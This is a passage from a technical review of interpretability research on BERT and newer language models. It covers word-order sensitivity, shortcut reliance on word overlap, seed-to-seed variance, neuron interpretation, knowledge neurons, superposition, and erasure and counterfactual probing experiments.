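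BERT itself trained on ordered text, so the result doesn't show that it ignores word order. Ettinger tested BERT's sensitivity to word order with sentence pairs containing the same words, such as "which customer the waitress had served" and "which waitress the customer had served". BERT-large gave the final verb a higher probability after the sensible order in 86.4% of cases, and BERT-base in 75%. Only word order can explain that preference, but it was often slight. BERT-large's two probabilities differed by more than 0.01 in only 43.2% of cases.

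In *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It*, Abdou and others (2022) re-examined the models that Sinha and others had trained on shuffled text, and found that they still held information about the original word order. Some of it came from the way the text was shuffled. Sinha and others had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a split word stayed together in the right order, which taught the models something about which positions are neighbours. Even when Abdou and others shuffled after splitting, the models still picked up some order information, because a sentence's length is related to which words are likely to be in it.

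They also showed that the standard tasks were poorly suited to detecting the effects of word order. Other language tasks did require knowledge of word order, often more than a model could learn from further training alone. So claim 12, that pretraining depends little on word order, is narrowed to a set of standard tasks on which a model can do well without using order much. Even on those tasks, the experiment didn't measure what it was designed to measure, because Sinha's models were never entirely free of order information.

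### Word overlap

Researchers often fine-tune BERT, or train it further on a specific task. One popular task is to judge whether a first sentence implies a second, using the 393,000 training examples in a dataset called MNLI. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned a shortcut of answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This shortcut usually gives the right answer on MNLI, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same.

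They built a test set, HANS, on which this shortcut and two related ones give the wrong answer half the time. A fine-tuned BERT did very poorly on it, usually answering "yes" when the correct answer was "no", as a model relying on the shortcuts would.

The BERT model tested earlier came from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning. Their accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On sentences where the subject and object, such as the doctor and the lawyer, had swapped places, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

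A researcher with only one of these models could have concluded that BERT always relies on word overlap or that it mostly doesn't, and the MNLI score would not have shown that other runs behaved differently. Claim 13, that fine-tuned BERT relies on word overlap, is narrowed because the strength of the reliance depends on the run. The tendency is real, since even the best run got a third of these easy cases wrong. But the evidence is behavioural, and a test built around a shortcut can't identify the computation that produces the errors.

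### One checkpoint is a sample of one

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Training BERT again from another seed gives a different checkpoint. Testing one checkpoint on 10,000 sentences gives a precise estimate for that checkpoint, but doesn't show how much the results would differ for another.

Few groups could afford to retrain BERT, so most papers used the copies that Google had released. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds and published all 25 models. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. On most standard tasks, the original BERT's score fell within the range of the new models' scores. The original beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions but was worse than them at answering questions about a passage. Sellam and colleagues could not reproduce the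 original training setup exactly, which may partly explain these differences.

They also proposed a way to calculate the uncertainty. If L(s) is the accuracy of the model with seed s, the quantity to report is the average over n seeds:

average accuracy = (1 ÷ n) Σ L(s)

To find the margin of error, a program repeatedly draws random samples of the seeds and test questions, allowing repeats in both, and recalculates the average each time. The spread of these averages reflects the limited number of both models and questions. With one checkpoint, the program would draw the same model every time, so the spread would reflect only the limited number of questions.

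Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, showed how much this can matter. They trained five copies each of BERT-base and BERT-large and ran three tests for social bias on them. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs both count how often a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its opposite, so a neutral model would score 50%. The figures for BERT-base were:

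| Test | Average of five runs (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all categories | 57.1 | 2.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 68.9 | 8.0 |
| StereoSet, all categories | 57.4 | 0.7 |
| StereoSet, religion | 51.8 | 2.8 |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | 91.2 | 0.3 |

The overall StereoSet score was fairly stable, but scores for single categories often were not. CrowS-Pairs also showed a strong bias on religion, while StereoSet showed almost none. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 religion examples, which helps explain the large swings in that category's score. On many examples, the five models split three to two on the answer.

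The third test, SEAT, uses a model's representations instead of its probabilities. It measures, for example, whether the vectors for one group of sentences lie closer to those for pleasant or unpleasant sentences. On some versions of this test, two copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed gave opposite results. Aribandi and colleagues suggest that training pushes a model to produce good probabilities but does little to directly constrain how its vectors are arranged. If so, repeated training runs are even more important for testing claims about the geometry of representations than for testing claims about behaviour.

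In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared the internals of the 25 MultiBERTs. For pairs of models, they trained a reversible network to convert one model's sentence representations into the other's, and measured the remaining error. Lower layers matched better than higher ones, and attention weights matched better than representations. Fine-tuning made the models less alike. Because the converting network is flexible, a poor match is more informative than a good one, which doesn't show that a particular direction or neuron has the same role in both models. The poor matches suggest that findings about BERT's upper layers, or from a single fine-tuning run, are the least likely to hold when the model is retrained.

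## Single neurons and what they represent

It is hard to establish what one neuron does, even in a single copy of BERT. Researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model, record the neuron's activation (its value) for each token or sentence, and read the ten or so examples where the activation was highest. If most of these examples are about music, they call the neuron a music neuron. Researchers had already used this method on image models, where some neurons respond to recognisable objects.

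### One unit, four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, applied the procedure to BERT-base with 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a general sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. The sentences that most activated unit 221 seemed to follow different patterns in different sources. The top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from the question-answering passages began with dates, and those from the novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

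To find out how common this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences and looked for a shared pattern. They didn't know whether the sentences were the top examples for a unit, the top examples for a random direction, or a random sample. A random direction is a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers in the representation.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
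|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for one unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

A unit's top examples do have more in common than random sentences, but no more than the top examples for a random direction. The patterns also changed with the text, and the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four collections.

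Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so those furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so a different cluster of neighbours ranks highest in each one. Unusual sentences contributed too. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others took up 48% of all top-ten places, although the illusion persisted without them. Some annotators were also much quicker than others to see a pattern.

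Some directions did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a unit's value rose. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of pairs of a unit and a common word, compared with 1.7% by chance. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce across all four. Most of the trends in any one collection did not hold in all the others.

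These "neurons" were entries in BERT's final representation of the token that opens each sentence, not neurons in a feed-forward network. Each feed-forward neuron applies its own nonlinear function, which gives researchers more reason to expect meaning in a single neuron than in an arbitrary mixture of neurons. The result for random directions might therefore not extend to feed-forward neurons.

Evidence on feed-forward neurons from the next few years was also discouraging. In 2023, Steven Bills and others at OpenAI used a language model to describe another model's neurons from text that activated them. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, cite a reassessment by Jing Huang and others, which found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and that interventions based on the descriptions had little or no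 causal effect.

Claim 14, that top-activating examples show what a neuron represents, failed. The evidence was that a neuron's top-activating examples had something obvious in common, but so did the top-activating examples for Bolukbasi's random directions. The examples can still suggest what a neuron might do, but a researcher then has to test the idea on other kinds of text and by changing the neuron's value.

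### Knowledge neurons

More ambitiously, some researchers tried to find the neurons responsible for particular facts. This work began with a proposal by Mor Geva and others that feed-forward networks work like a memory. Each neuron compares the incoming representation with its input weights, called its key. The better the match, the more the neuron adds of its output vector, called its value. These keys and values are separate from those in attention heads. A neuron whose key matched "the capital of Ireland" might have a value that makes "Dublin" more likely.

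Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT-base, using 27,738 facts with several wordings of each. For every wording, they blanked out the answer, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___", and gave each neuron a score:

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P is the probability that BERT gives to the correct answer when the neuron's activation is set to a given value. The formula adds up the effect on this probability as the activation rises from zero to w̄. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

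For each wording of a fact, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that passed this test for more than 70% of the fact's wordings. If the average was not between two and five neurons per fact, they moved the 70% threshold in steps of five points until it was. The final average of 4.13 can't be evidence that BERT stores facts compactly, because the procedure would have produced a similar number whether or not it does.

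Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. In comparison neurons selected only for being highly active, the same changes lowered the probability by 1.5% and 1.3%, respectively.

The first of these results is less impressive than it seems. Since the formula changes only one neuron, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the amount by which the probability drops when that neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues therefore showed that removing neurons lowers the probability of the answer, but they had chosen those neurons because removing them did so. The effects are also relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and BERT might well still give the same answer.

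Other evidence in the paper is more independent. Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and blanked out the answer. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these sentences, compared with 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first half and −0.018 on random ones. The neurons were also fairly specific, since two facts of different types shared only 0.09 neurons on average. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23, so some of the neurons probably reflect the type of fact more than the fact itself.

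### The same search finds grammar

Niu and colleagues used Dai's method to look for neurons tied to the agreement between words like "this" or "those" and the noun that follows, which hardly anyone would call a fact. The method worked just as well. In BERT, it identified one neuron for 93% of the noun pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and another for every pairing with "these" or "those". It identified neither neuron for pairings of the opposite grammatical number.

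Setting the plural neuron to zero made BERT less likely to use "these" and "those", and also "two", "both" and "several", which had played no part in finding the neuron. But it also made "scattered" less likely. Plurals are more common after "scattered", but grammar doesn't require them, since English allows "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, and that this pattern happens to resemble a grammatical rule.

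Setting the neurons to zero had little effect on BERT's choices. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the simplest set of sentences and by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three other sets. Niu and colleagues also cite tests by Yunzhi Yao and others of factual edits that used knowledge neurons in two later models. The edits produced the intended new answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

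Finding grammar in a few neurons means that Dai's search will pick out a small group of neurons for many regular patterns in text, so its success with facts is weak evidence that those neurons store knowledge. The grammar finding doesn't prove that facts are stored elsewhere. Niu and colleagues go further, arguing that feed-forward networks hold "token expression patterns" that do not amount to knowledge. Part of the dispute is over what counts as knowledge, since they expect a model that knows Ottawa is the capital of Canada to handle the reversed sentence too. They applied this test mainly to a method that edits whole layers, which is covered in "Located facts and circuits".

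Researchers still look for knowledge neurons, and *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that process images as well as text. In text models, the most recent evidence suggests that facts are spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from a fellowship project at Anthropic, that they usually had to alter many neurons before a model gave a wrong answer about a fact. Those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

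Claim 15, that individual neurons store individual facts, survived only in a narrower form. Small groups of neurons influence how probable a fact's answer is, and they respond to new sentences that express the fact. Dai and colleagues described their studies as preliminary and mostly wrote that the neurons "express" facts. The stronger version that others took from the paper failed. It was that a fact is located in a handful of neurons and that a researcher could delete it there.

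### Superposition

Single neurons were hard to interpret because some appeared to be polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. By 2022 many researchers explained this with the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network has more concepts to store than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

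Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic showed how this could work in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their network receives a list of features x, most of which are zero at any one time. It has to compress them into a shorter list h and then reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix the network learns, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose there are five features and h has only two numbers. If the features often occur together, the network stores only the two most important. If they are rare, it stores all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

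The five arrows usually interfere with each other only slightly. Suppose they all have length one and only the first feature is present. Before the offset and ReLU, the network computes 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours on the pentagon and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative values, and a suitable offset with slightly longer arrows can remove the 0.31s. But if two features that aren't neighbours are present together, each gets a value of only 0.19 while the absent feature between them gets 0.62, so the network would get this case wrong. When features are rare, two seldom occur together, so storing five is worth the occasional error. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes, for general readers, a larger version in which the network stored 400 features in 30 neurons.

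The toy model shows that superposition is possible and sometimes efficient, but not that superposition is why a neuron in GPT-2 responds to unrelated things. The numbers in h have no activation function, so they are more like the entries of a representation than feed-forward neurons. A neuron can also be polysemantic even when the network has enough neurons for every concept. If a network stores two concepts along the diagonals of two neurons, rather than one per neuron, both neurons will respond to both concepts.

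Even so, the hypothesis shaped the field. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Researchers increasingly trained sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and studied those features instead. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from language models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson still assumed that neurons are polysemantic and that models rely on superposition.

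### The return to neurons in 2026

Opinion on single neurons had already begun to shift. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons were as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as sparse autoencoder features. If neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts to be useful units of analysis, a trace through them should have needed many more units than a trace through features.

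Nick Cammarata made the most sweeping challenge in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked with Chris Olah on the image-model research that introduced superposition. The essay, which Cammarata calls a "working hypothesis", argues that they misread their main example. A car feature appeared to spread into dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from the combination. According to Cammarata, no later neuron does. Cammarata also retrained the image model with newer architectural features, keeping its size and data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. With less room, the network used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and did not mix unrelated ones.

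Cammarata's preliminary audits of neurons in language models covered Qwen3-32B. In newer models like this one, each neuron multiplies two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many of the apparent mixtures were extensions of an earlier function. One neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

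Earlier estimates were far lower. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, and that OpenAI's automated project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These figures can't be compared directly with the 90% because the models, tools and counting method have all changed. A neuron that does one job when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative now counts as two clean poles, although by the older definition it mixes two concepts. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations an analyst includes and on what counts as one concept.

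*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire with Cammarata as a co-author, reported experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter so little, a neuron that seems to respond to everything at low levels may still have a clear function when it fires strongly.

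They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Three tests measured how good the descriptions were:

- Another model used a description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- Replacing a neuron with activations predicted from its description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired after removing it. This test covered only strong activations.
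- Agents used descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most convincing, because it checks whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the model depends on. The first is easier to pass. The top sentences for Bolukbasi's random directions also shared recognisable patterns, and a description of those patterns might well have distinguished the sentences from random text. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, and they accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

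Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron appears to mix software with the Bible if judged only by its inputs, even though it adds the same word both times. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John, which is another reason not to rely on top-activating examples alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

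That figure depends on their tool for reading a neuron's output, the J-lens, which uses averaged gradients to identify the concepts a vector represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy gradients can corrupt the average, and they propose an improved version of the tool. The figure also covers only one moment at a time, so it doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron contributes over all the text a model might process.

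### Which models, and which text?

Goodfire's sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, LessWrong, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families that don't use mixture-of-experts. So even if every neuron were easy to describe, a full explanation of one predicted token could involve hundreds of thousands of them.

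Goodfire's own model also needed more neurons than the headline figure, because Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, out of the test. inneratom-ai calculates that with that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The router may also account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

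In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong writer, testingthewaters (2026), asked which texts the Goodfire results came from. Bolukbasi raised the same concern about BERT. testingthewaters suggests testing on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Such tests would be especially useful for safety, where the aim is often to explain or predict behaviour in unusual situations. A small rise in average loss could also hide much larger errors on rare kinds of text.

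Studies may disagree partly because they look for superposition in different places. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the representations that layers pass along, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the feed-forward neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. The toy model could then hold for representations and the 2026 findings for neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from vision. In AlexNet, an older image model, combinations of neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons did.

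Claim 16, that most neurons mix unrelated concepts because of superposition, is unsettled. The 2026 studies are good evidence that strong activations in several recent Qwen and Llama models usually have one function or a few related ones. But the studies didn't test BERT or GPT-2, and their results depend on how they treat weak activations and what they count as a single concept. Whether superposition is the cause is also unsettled, since neither the toy model nor the reread image examples can establish why a particular language-model neuron responds to unrelated text. The 90% figure still needs an independent check, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

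## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

Researchers have tested in two ways whether models use the information that probes find. They have trained models on tasks that don't require a property and checked whether a probe could still find it, and they have removed a property from trained models and checked whether the output changed.

### Properties a model does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy used MNLI, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence implies another. They kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 pairs. A model trained on these pairs gains nothing from distinguishing past tense from present. For comparison, they trained the same models on random samples of the same size from the full dataset.

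Probes detected tense about equally well in models that had no use for it (78% to 83% accuracy) and in models that needed it (80% to 83%), where guessing would score 50%. Datasets with only singular subjects or only singular objects gave similar results. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so it could not have memorised the answers.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When one model started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61%. But even with random vectors, probes did equally well whether or not the model's task required the property.

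An automatic parser had sorted the sentences by tense and probably let some present-tense ones through. An artificial task, in which a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter, avoided this problem. Half of the strings, chosen at random, also contained a "c". A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it had nothing to do with the task. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information.

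These models were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, not transformers. The method is also hard to apply to BERT, because almost any grammatical property could help a model fill in blanks. To test which properties BERT uses, researchers had to intervene on its internal representations.

### How erasure works

*Amnesic probing* removes a property from a model's representations and measures the damage. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did it as follows:

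1. Train a linear probe for the property. Its weights define a direction θ in the space of representations.
2. Remove the part of each representation r that lies along θ: r′ = r − (θ·r ÷ θ·θ) θ. In matrix form, r′ = (I − θθᵀ/‖θ‖²) r.
3. Train a new probe on the altered representations and remove its direction too. Repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered representations through the rest of the model and see how much worse its predictions are.
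5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original representations and compare.

Suppose that representations have only two numbers. The first is positive for singular verbs and negative for plural ones, and the second is positive for past tense and negative for present:

| Verb | Representation | After erasing θ = (1, 0) | After erasing θ = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.2, −0.4) |
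| were | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| is | (3, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, −2) |
| are | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.2, 0.4) |

If a probe for grammatical number finds the direction (1, 0), removing that direction makes "was" and "were" identical. This erases their number but leaves their tense intact.

Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, and several directions may each carry part of a property. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced the procedure to remove attributes such as gender, therefore repeats the projection. Each round removes one direction per label, so the total number removed can become very large for a property with many labels.

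### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues erased six properties from BERT-base's final layer. The table shows their results for hidden words, which BERT normally predicts correctly about 57% of the time.

| Property | Labels | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after random removal (%) | Words correct after erasure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (subject, object and so on) | 41 | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
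| Part of speech, detailed | 45 | 78.3 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, broad | 12 | 84.4 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named entities | 19 | 90.7 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 85.5 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 83.2 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The broad part-of-speech result is the most informative. Removing the 240 directions that probes had found lowered BERT's accuracy by over 20 points, while removing 240 random directions hardly changed it. Accuracy fell mainly on function words. It dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

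The result for grammatical roles is uninformative. BERT-base's representations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 820 directions, some of them overlapping, left almost nothing to predict from.

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can find but the model hardly uses. Probes identify them with about 84% accuracy, yet erasing them from the final layer made almost no difference to BERT's predictions. Erasing them from layers 5 to 7 did more harm, so BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and then retain them without using them.

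Elazar and colleagues found essentially no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and how much BERT used it (p = 0.87) when BERT could see the words. For the hidden words in the table, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the accuracy BERT lost when the property was erased is negative, at −0.71. Six properties are too few to establish either figure, and properties with many labels are both harder to probe and more destructive to erase. Still, the results rule out inferring a property's importance from its probe accuracy.

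### Erasing the wrong thing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that erasing a property can damage a model that never used it. In the verb example, a probe with the direction (2, 1) also identifies the number of all four verbs correctly, but it relies partly on tense. Erasing its direction makes the second coordinate of "was" negative and that of "are" positive, so any later part of the model that uses only tense would treat "was" as present and "are" as past. A researcher who saw these errors would wrongly conclude that the model had been using number.

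Kumar and colleagues proved that a common kind of linear probe will slant like this toward other features if they also help separate the hardest training examples, even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Later rounds of erasure cannot undo the damage, and enough of them can destroy all the information in the representation.

They confirmed this with classifiers trained not to use a given property. One judged whether two sentences contradict each other without relying on negation words such as "never". Erasing negation should not have affected it, but its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used for erasure. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier was *more* sensitive to the unwanted property after some rounds of erasure than before erasure began.

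The comparison with random directions does not fully answer this criticism, because a slanted probe systematically lines up with correlated features, while a random direction rarely lines up with anything the model uses. A second control by Elazar and colleagues helps more. They gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered completely for broad part of speech but reached only 20% for grammatical roles.

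### Smaller erasures and a rerun

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with a formula. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average representation. Erasure therefore only has to make the averages equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest possible average change:

r′ = r − W⁺PW(r − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the representations. W rescales the space so that every direction varies equally and independently, P picks out the directions along which the class averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For 18 part-of-speech labels in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while the older method removed 360.

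The choice of erasure method changed which layers appeared to matter most. With the words visible, the older method did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. *LEACE* also reports the effect of erasing part of speech from every layer of seven models that predict the next token. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Another method raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 obtained by predicting tokens from their frequencies alone. A researcher using only that method would therefore have greatly overestimated the model's reliance on part of speech.

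Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the six amnesic probing experiments. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words, which was 57.0% before any erasure.

| Property | Older method (%) | Same number of random directions (%) | LEACE (%) | Same number of random directions (%) |
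|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 17.0 | 9.2 | 48.2 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 13.9 | 4.7 | 37.6 | 56.6 |
| Part of speech, broad | 33.3 | 54.3 | 50.4 | 56.7 |

With the older method, random removal did more harm than erasure for two of the three properties, so the original finding on detailed part of speech did not replicate. With LEACE, erasure did more harm than random removal for all three. Mean projection, a simpler single-step method from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), gave similar results. BERT seems to use these properties, but much less than the first experiments suggested. The effect of erasing broad part of speech fell from about 24 points to less than 7.

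Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report only one run of each experiment, and they could not get the data for named entities and phrase boundaries. LEACE can also alter properties correlated with the one it targets. If most singular verbs in the sample were in the past tense and most plural ones in the present, the class averages would differ in tense as well as number, and making them equal would change both. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant, SPLINCE, that protects the representation's relationship with a chosen task label, but a researcher has to know in advance what to protect. All these methods remove only what a linear classifier can read, so later layers might still recover the property in some other way.

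Claim 17, that a model uses the information a probe can recover, does not hold in general. The models Ravichander tested kept information their task did not need, and BERT's final layer hardly uses phrase boundaries, though a probe can recover them. The claim was true for part of speech, but it took an intervention to show that.

### Turning singular into plural

A drop in accuracy after erasure is hard to interpret, because many kinds of damage can cause one. A stricter test is to change a property to its opposite and predict the particular mistake that should follow. If b₁ to bₖ are perpendicular directions of length one that carry the property, and λⱼ is the representation's value along bⱼ, the edit is

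r′ = r − α Σ λⱼbⱼ

Setting α to 1 erases the property, and setting it to 2 produces a mirror image. In the example above, α = 2 would move "was" from (3, 1) to (−3, 1), the position of "were".

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, first tried such edits on a property related to agreement. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". They edited BERT's representation of the blank to indicate that it was inside the clause, which should make BERT more likely to choose "are". It did, but only when they edited the middle layers, and the probability of the wrong verb rose by at most 14 percentage points. As predicted, the edits had no effect when both nouns had the same number. Probes could read the clause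 boundary from every layer, so this is another case where recoverable information had no detectable use in some layers.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used repeated probes to erase number from BERT on sentences from Wikipedia. Erasing it at the subject harmed agreement up to layer 8, while erasing it at the blank where the verb belongs did so only after layer 9, so the information must move from one to the other in between or earlier. Erasing directions learned from verbs had no effect on nouns, and vice versa, so BERT encodes number differently for the two. This also partly answers the worry about collateral damage, since erasing the wrong word class's directions did little harm.

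Information about the subject's grammatical number mostly reaches the blank indirectly, through other words. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the blank from attending to the subject across a range of layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points. When they stopped every token from attending to the subject, it fell by up to 40.

Hao and Linzen report the largest effects in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023). They found eight directions that encode subject number and reversed the representations along them. BERT originally chose correctly between "is" and "are" 91.7% of the time. After they edited every position at layer 8, it chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time, whereas merely damaging the representations would have pushed accuracy towards 50%.

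Where an edit works depends on the layer and on whether a word other than the subject also reveals the subject's number. For example, "admires" shows that the subject is singular in "The author that admires the teachers is happy", but in "The author that the teachers admire is happy", "author" is the only word before the main verb that shows this.

| Edit to BERT-base | Where | Effect on the verb |
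|---|---|---|
| Treat the blank as inside the clause | Blank, layers 5 to 8 | More errors, by up to 14 points |
| Erase number | Subject, up to layer 8 | More errors |
| Erase number | Blank, after layer 9 | More errors |
| Reverse number, no other cue | Subject, layers 0 to 6 | Almost always wrong |
| Reverse number, with another cue | Subject only, or subject and the other verb | No effect |
| Reverse number | All positions, layer 8 | Wrong 84.6% of the time |
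| Reverse number | Blank, layer 12 | Wrong 92.4% of the time |

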